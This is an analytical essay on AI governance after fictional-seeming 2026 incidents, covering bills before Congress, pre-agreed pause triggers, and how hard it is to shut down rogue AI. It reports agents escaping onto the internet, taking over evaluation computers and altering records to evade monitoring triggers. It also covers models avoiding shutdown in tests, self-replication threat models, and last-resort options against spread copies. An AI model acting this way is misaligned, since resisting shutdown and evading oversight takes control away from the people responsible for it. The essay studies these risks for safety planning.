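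The elections of 3 November changed what Congress might do. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of 100 in the Senate, and they take control in January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI that had been proposed by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for testing advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would also require approval before any advanced model's release.

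Passing a bill is still difficult. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin explains that a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. If every Democrat voted for it, a bill would still need four Republican senators to pass, and 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to survive a veto. Wiblin thinks that is unlikely at present levels of concern, unless Congress weakens the rules until they do little. He thinks narrower measures, including mandatory incident reports to Congress, are more likely to pass.

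The July attack's effect on the vote is also hard to judge. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. The question combined two subjects, so a voter angry about electricity bills would have given the same answer as one afraid of rogue agents. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that covers, among other things, data centres' effect on electricity customers. Congress could therefore respond strongly to public anger about AI while doing little about the danger shown in July.

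Australia had suffered less damage than Hugging Face, but once its leaders knew, it quickly set up a taskforce, began a review and considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since admitted that its first responses "fell short". The episode has also strengthened the government's case for the AI safety law it plans to introduce in 2027.

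By early December, companies had changed some decisions within days or weeks, while the American and Australian legislatures had yet to pass a law in response. This was quick by aviation standards, but it gave little protection against a second incident in the autumn. The record supports Yudkowsky and Soares on the need to prepare, but not their stronger suggestion that people will be indifferent to such warnings.

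### Rules agreed in advance

Governments and companies could save time by deciding beforehand what they will do. The simplest rule is a reporting deadline. If a law had given OpenAI three days to report the Medicare breach after finding it, Australia would have heard after 57 days instead of 83. A duty officer who read such reports at any hour could have saved most of another nine days. Neither measure would have shortened the 54 days before anyone noticed the breach.

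A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can do harm by discouraging companies from looking for incidents, since they only have to report what they find. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of its old records and got into trouble for what it found. A law could reduce this problem by requiring companies to monitor their agents and search past records, and by punishing a breach more severely when someone else finds it first.

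Another approach is to state in advance what will trigger a pause. OpenAI now expects staff to stop an activity after its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The alert of 27 June was genuine, and responders traced it to agents in a test, but staff let the test continue. The new rule would have required them to stop it, two weeks before the attack, but only if the alert met OpenAI's own definition of most severe.

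This makes the rule easy to game. A manager who wants to keep a run going can class an incident as minor or call it a software fault. A company can also drop a trigger that has become inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its old pledge to pause. If a trigger depends on records that agents can alter, they might also keep it from going off, using the methods they tried in July. Equipment that agents can't reach would have to collect the evidence.

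People may also ignore a trigger because it goes off too often. Suppose a monitor checks a million agent runs a day and wrongly flags one in 100,000, so staff get ten false alarms a day. If a real emergency came once every ten weeks, they would see about 700 false alarms for each real one, and someone who dismissed every alarm would be right 99.9% of the time. A company could test whether staff still respond to alarms by planting staged incidents among the usual alerts and letting an outside auditor publish how often staff stopped them in time.

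Serious incidents could also trigger outside investigations. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review inquiries into the worst ones. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader criticised the restrictions OpenAI had placed on the investigators. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, and suggested that the law should require it for incidents above a set severity.

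Much would depend on how that law measured severity. Air crashes are easy to rank by deaths and damage, but the July attack did so little harm that it might not have met a threshold based on either. The law could instead base its threshold on what the agents did. If it had required an inquiry whenever agents got onto the internet against their developer's restrictions, OpenAI would have had to call in investigators in late May, about six weeks before the attack.

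## Whether AI systems could still be shut down

An inquiry into how agents got onto the internet is useful only if people can still stop the agents. If they can, they may recover from an unwise training run, a theft or an ignored warning, though perhaps with heavy losses. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control partly as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*).

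How hard it would be to shut a system down depends mainly on where it runs and who relies on it. The speeds in the table are rough.

| Where the system is | Who could stop it | How | How fast | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In its developer's data centres | The developer, or a government that orders it to | Stop the programs or cut the power | Hours, once somebody decides | Lost research and income; customers lose service |
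| On computers elsewhere | Many computer owners, cloud companies and police forces | Find and remove every copy | Months, if at all | Disruption for people who share those computers and networks |
| Inside essential services | The operators, or their government | Change to another system or to manual work | As long as the fallback takes to start | Services fail wherever there is no fallback |

### Inside the developer's data centres

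A developer can stop the programs that run a model, and if that fails it can cut the power. This works even when the model's agents are doing harm on another continent, as long as the model runs in a data centre the developer controls. The model behind the July attack on Hugging Face stayed with OpenAI, so OpenAI could deactivate it.

Anthropic took less than seven hours to disable Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers after receiving a US government order against them. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to a company statement that Willison (2026) quotes. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic announced the same day that it had disabled both models. This was an easy test because the company cooperated, the models did nothing to resist, and Anthropic only had to cut off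 customers, which is simpler than stopping every copy that its own staff and agents are using.

A model that resisted shutdown would be harder to stop. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and that a rogue AI could copy itself to any servers it had access to. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes tests by Palisade Research in which some OpenAI models avoided being shut down, sometimes even after being told to allow it. The July agents had also taken control of the computers that ran their evaluation, and a stop command sent through such computers might never arrive. The developer therefore needs a way to cut the power without relying on any computer the model can reach.

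Christiano told Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of controlling it. It would still need electricity, so to keep running it would have to deceive or persuade the people who could turn the power off, or get out before they acted.

### Copies on computers elsewhere

Once a thief or the model itself has copied the model's weights, the developer can no longer shut down every copy. In 2024, METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, an early analysis of AI systems that spread copies of themselves over the internet. To persist, such a system would need to pay for computers or steal the use of them, stay hidden well enough to keep them, and spread to new ones.

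Computers are probably the tightest limit, because an AI would need money and concealment mainly to get computers and keep them. Suppose a model takes up one terabyte and an AI processor can hold 100 gigabytes. One working copy then needs at least ten processors, far more than anyone has at home. If ten processors cost $30 an hour to rent, a thousand copies would have to earn about $260 million a year to cover the rent. Investigators can trace the payments and customers of an operation that size, and cloud companies could help by checking the identity of anyone who rents that much computing power. But a smaller version of the model would need fewer processors, and a thousand copies running in different places might look like ordinary customers.

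Investigators would also have to remove copies faster than they spread. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and the number doubles every month, or grows about 2.3% a day. If investigators remove 2% of the copies a day, the number still rises. If they remove 5% a day, the number falls, but reaching a single copy takes more than eight months. If they then stop looking, that copy could become 1,000 again in ten months.

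The UK's AI Security Institute has tested whether models could do any of this. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that covers getting resources, copying weights out of a developer's systems, installing them on new computers and keeping them running there for a long time. The five frontier models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time, but they succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving quickly. The Institute has since reported that success on component tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

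The Institute cautions that these results come from controlled tests and that real conditions would be harder. A model would also have to get through all four stages. If it had a 60% chance at each, and the chances were independent, it would succeed only 13% of the time. It would do better if it could fail without being noticed and try again. The agents of July 2026 managed part of the process when they got into other people's computers, but this is not evidence that they could have installed a frontier model there and kept it running.

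### RAND's last-resort options

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three options for the United States if copies of a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity. He looked for options with global reach that the country could use alone and at short notice.

The most violent option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. Even then, the effect on computers is very uncertain. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, and a data centre might survive while the power grid around it failed. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of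 a nuclear war. If the AI survived, people would have crippled the electricity and communications they needed to fight it. Vermeer concludes that this may not be viable.

The United States could instead try to shut down the internet, which would stop copies from spreading and coordinating. One way is to disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its root servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States, so Vermeer considers this more tractable than the other methods he describes. But other computers store their own copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a clever AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

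Another way is to get the largest network operators to stop routing traffic, but most of them are probably outside the United States. Cutting physical connections would be more robust. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But some traffic would get through, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points, as well as satellites and private cables.

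Any of these methods would do great harm, because banks, emergency services and industrial control systems rely on the internet. They would also leave every copy of the AI in place, and people would have to coordinate the search for those copies without the internet.

The last option is to send other AI tools after the rogue AI. One kind would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing time the rogue AI needed, while another would hunt for copies and delete them. The hunter would have whole data centres to run on, whereas the rogue AI might have to rely on stolen computing time. But a hunter restricted enough for people to control might be too weak to win, and giving it the freedom it needed might create a second rogue AI. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than pulses or an internet shutdown, but calls them highly speculative.

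He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that countries should plan together before a crisis and concentrate on preventing one. This conclusion applies to an AI that has already spread worldwide. He deliberately left out local measures, and says that cutting the power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better where people know which computers to target. The options for shutdown therefore get much worse as the copies spread, and a government that waits for certainty may have only the worst ones left.

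### Systems that people rely on

Operators may be unable to shut down an AI system that runs hospitals or a power grid, even if they know which building it is in and where the switch is. This is the soft point of no return that Alfour describes. The more harm a shutdown would do, the surer officials have to be of the danger before they order one. Suppose switching off a country's hospital systems would cause 2,000 deaths, and leaving a dangerous AI on might cause a million. If officials have only those two choices and count only deaths, they should switch it off when the chance of disaster is above 0.2%. If hospitals have a manual fallback that cuts the deaths from a shutdown to 20, the threshold falls to 0.002%.

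In practice, officials would probably wait for much stronger evidence than that, because voters would see the deaths from the shutdown and might never believe it had prevented a disaster. A working fallback makes the decision easier for officials who fear blame as well as for those who weigh only the expected harms. It also makes a false alarm less damaging, so people can respond to weaker signs.

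Competition makes shutting down AI systems riskier. According to BetaKit, Christiano also sees risks in not using powerful AI while other people, companies and countries do. An army that switched off its AI during a war could lose.

### Christiano's argument and the case from hardware

In his second Hinton Lecture, Christiano argued that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds, partly because AI systems could have advantages in a conflict. Gibbs mainly reports his argument that an AI resisting a government's attempt to shut it down could confuse people about what was happening. An ordinary person would not know whether the trouble came from the AI itself or from a government or technology company abusing AI.

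Engineers at a data centre could be physically able to stop an AI but have no way to know whom to obey. For example, a minister might order them to cut the power, then seem to cancel the order in a video call a minute later. Some local politicians might sincerely believe the original order was part of a coup.

Christiano also worries that people would have little time to respond. He describes AI going from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, and says that perhaps "our brakes are not good enough" already. He thinks one of the most likely routes to disaster is that the United States decides development is unsafe only after an adversary has obtained the technology. The US government could then shut down every American data centre without stopping the danger.

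The opposing argument is that people could still shut AI systems down because of the hardware they need. Frontier models run on specialised processors, which are scarce compared with ordinary computers. Many of these processors are kept together in data centres that depend on people for electricity, cooling and repairs. The AI can't move or hide these buildings, so people who know where they are can cut off the power.

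People could stop an AI much faster by cutting off its electricity than by refusing to repair its hardware. A data centre disconnected from the grid runs only until its backup power runs out. But if a tenth of its remaining processors failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still be working after six and a half years. An AI with robots to maintain its hardware could avoid even this slow decline. BetaKit reports that Christiano expects more powerful systems to be able to commandeer robots and other infrastructure.

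Concentration helps less if every site has to comply. Suppose 50 data centres around the world could run a dangerous model, and each has a 95% chance of shutting down within a day of a request. On average, 47 or 48 would shut down in time, which would remove most of the AI's computing power, but the chance that all 50 would is only 8%. The shutdown succeeds if the AI needs thousands of processors in one place to do serious harm, but may fail if a single site is enough for it to survive and spread again.

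Better preparation could improve these odds. Clark discusses technical ways for governments to intervene suddenly on computing power worldwide, or to slow or stop production of the most advanced chips. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, says in ERR's *TI pioneer* that nobody could simply switch off a clever AI. He wants a cryptographic stop code that a misbehaving model can't crack, disable or escape by copying itself, and safety locks that manufacturers build into chips. Chips already in use would presumably lack these locks, so a rogue AI could look for older chips.

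People might also gain time by protecting whatever a rogue AI would attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* describes a RAND paper's optimistic assessment of practical safeguards for US infrastructure, even against a future superintelligence. Such safeguards would help against a misaligned AI, a stolen model or a hostile state, but they would have to work against an attacker more capable than their designers.

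The hardware argument is strong for late 2026, because the best models still depend on data centers that people run, and a determined government could shut down the ones on its own territory. Christiano's argument is better as a warning about how quickly and how well a government would make that decision. His argument would be much stronger if an AI had enough human allies or robots to keep some data centers running against a government's wishes.

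### Costly recovery and no recovery

Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), sorts losses of control into three categories by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. Its economic damage is below the level at which US agencies treat an event as a national one. A bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at enormous cost. A strict loss of control, such as one that causes human extinction, is permanent and as severe as possible.

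The attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare breach were both deviations by this standard. If copies of a stolen model caused widespread damage during the eight months it took to remove them, that would be a bounded loss of control. An internet shutdown that stopped a rogue AI but wrecked the world economy would be one too. In both cases, people could still rebuild and do better next time.

The scheme is less helpful near the boundary that matters most. Stix and colleagues charted 12 scenarios from the literature, but used economic damage as a stand-in for both severity and persistence. An irreversible failure that did little economic damage would therefore look mild. They also left out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, so the scheme has no clear place for a world in which people live comfortably under AI systems they can't switch off. That world would also be past recovery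 by the definition of catastrophe in the first section.

Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability for one fault to cause a loss of control. The fault could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. People would have to prevent or contain such faults indefinitely. Limiting each system's permissions, as Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest, would make this easier.

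### Emergency powers in late 2026

The strongest American precedent for shutting down an AI system is the June order against Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The order was an export control that barred only foreign nationals, so a company able to check nationality might have kept serving Americans. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need such checks. If companies adopt them, the same legal tool could be less effective at shutting down a system in an emergency.

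The order also shows the drawbacks of using such a broad power. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, which made it hard for the company to offer a narrower remedy. Security experts led by Alex Stamos complained that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it, according to Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*.

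Other rules deal mainly with preparation and reporting. According to Stix and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that frontier developers should identify, respond to and report. The EU code requires the companies it covers to assess and reduce the risk. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the US Department of Energy evaluate how likely such incidents are, including cases in which a system subverts its "oversight or shutdown mechanisms". These duties could help people notice a danger sooner, but people would still need a way to stop the model.

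The three bills before Congress would let the government block dangerous models, and Amodei has proposed a power to halt training and internal use. OpenAI staff now have a standing instruction to stop work after the most severe alerts. All of these measures apply to a developer that still controls its model. None would let the United States switch off copies running in another country, so it would need that country's help. It could send a request to China through the two countries' new channel for AI incidents, but the Chinese government would still have to find the computers and agree to act.

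Stix and colleagues call for emergency response plans that are wide-reaching and easy to put into effect. A useful plan would name the people who can order a shutdown, their deputies and the sites their orders cover, and set out how to prove that an order is genuine. It would also specify who may order a restart, since a company that is losing money will want to restart before anyone has found the fault.

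### An exercise that would test shutdown

In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack. About a week into the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure for unknown reasons. Working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. In the real attack in July, that took OpenAI nine days. The exercise was a good test of the advice a president might get, but participants didn't have to switch anything off.

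A fuller test would cover the whole shutdown process, from detecting the first sign of trouble to switching off the last machine. Barrett and colleagues use a method from safety engineering that models a system as a control loop. Sensors detect what is happening, a controller interprets this information and decides what to do, and actuators carry out the decision, with delays along the way. A shutdown can fail at any of these points, so an exercise that starts with a clear order from the chief executive would skip the parts that failed in 2026.

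An outside auditor could secretly place 100 harmless programs on a developer's computers and on rented ones elsewhere, then trigger an ambiguous alert. Staff would have to work out what was happening and stop every program without using the company's own models or any computer those models could control. The auditor would also send staff some forged orders cancelling the shutdown, to test for the confusion that Christiano describes. The auditor would mainly measure how long it took until the last program stopped and how many programs staff missed.

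In a real emergency nobody would know how many copies there were, but two teams searching separately could estimate the number. Suppose one team finds 80 copies and the other finds 60, including 48 that the first team also found. The second team has found 60% of the first team's copies, so if the searches are independent, it has probably found about 60% of all copies, and the total is about 100. Together the teams have found 92, so about eight are still running. If some copies are so well hidden that both teams would miss them, the true number is higher. The exercise would show how far off such estimates tend to be.

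One successful drill would prove little. A developer would need 59 successful drills in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 would fail, which would take slightly more than a year at one drill a week. Hospitals and electricity companies could test their fallbacks less often but for longer, by running a site without AI for a week and recording what went wrong. If the staff had forgotten how to do essential work, the operator would find out while it could still turn the AI back on.

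The results would be most useful when compared with the time a model needs to escape, such as the nine days it would take to copy a terabyte of weights at 10 megabits a second. If staff usually took two weeks to stop everything, the model could already be running elsewhere when they cut the power.
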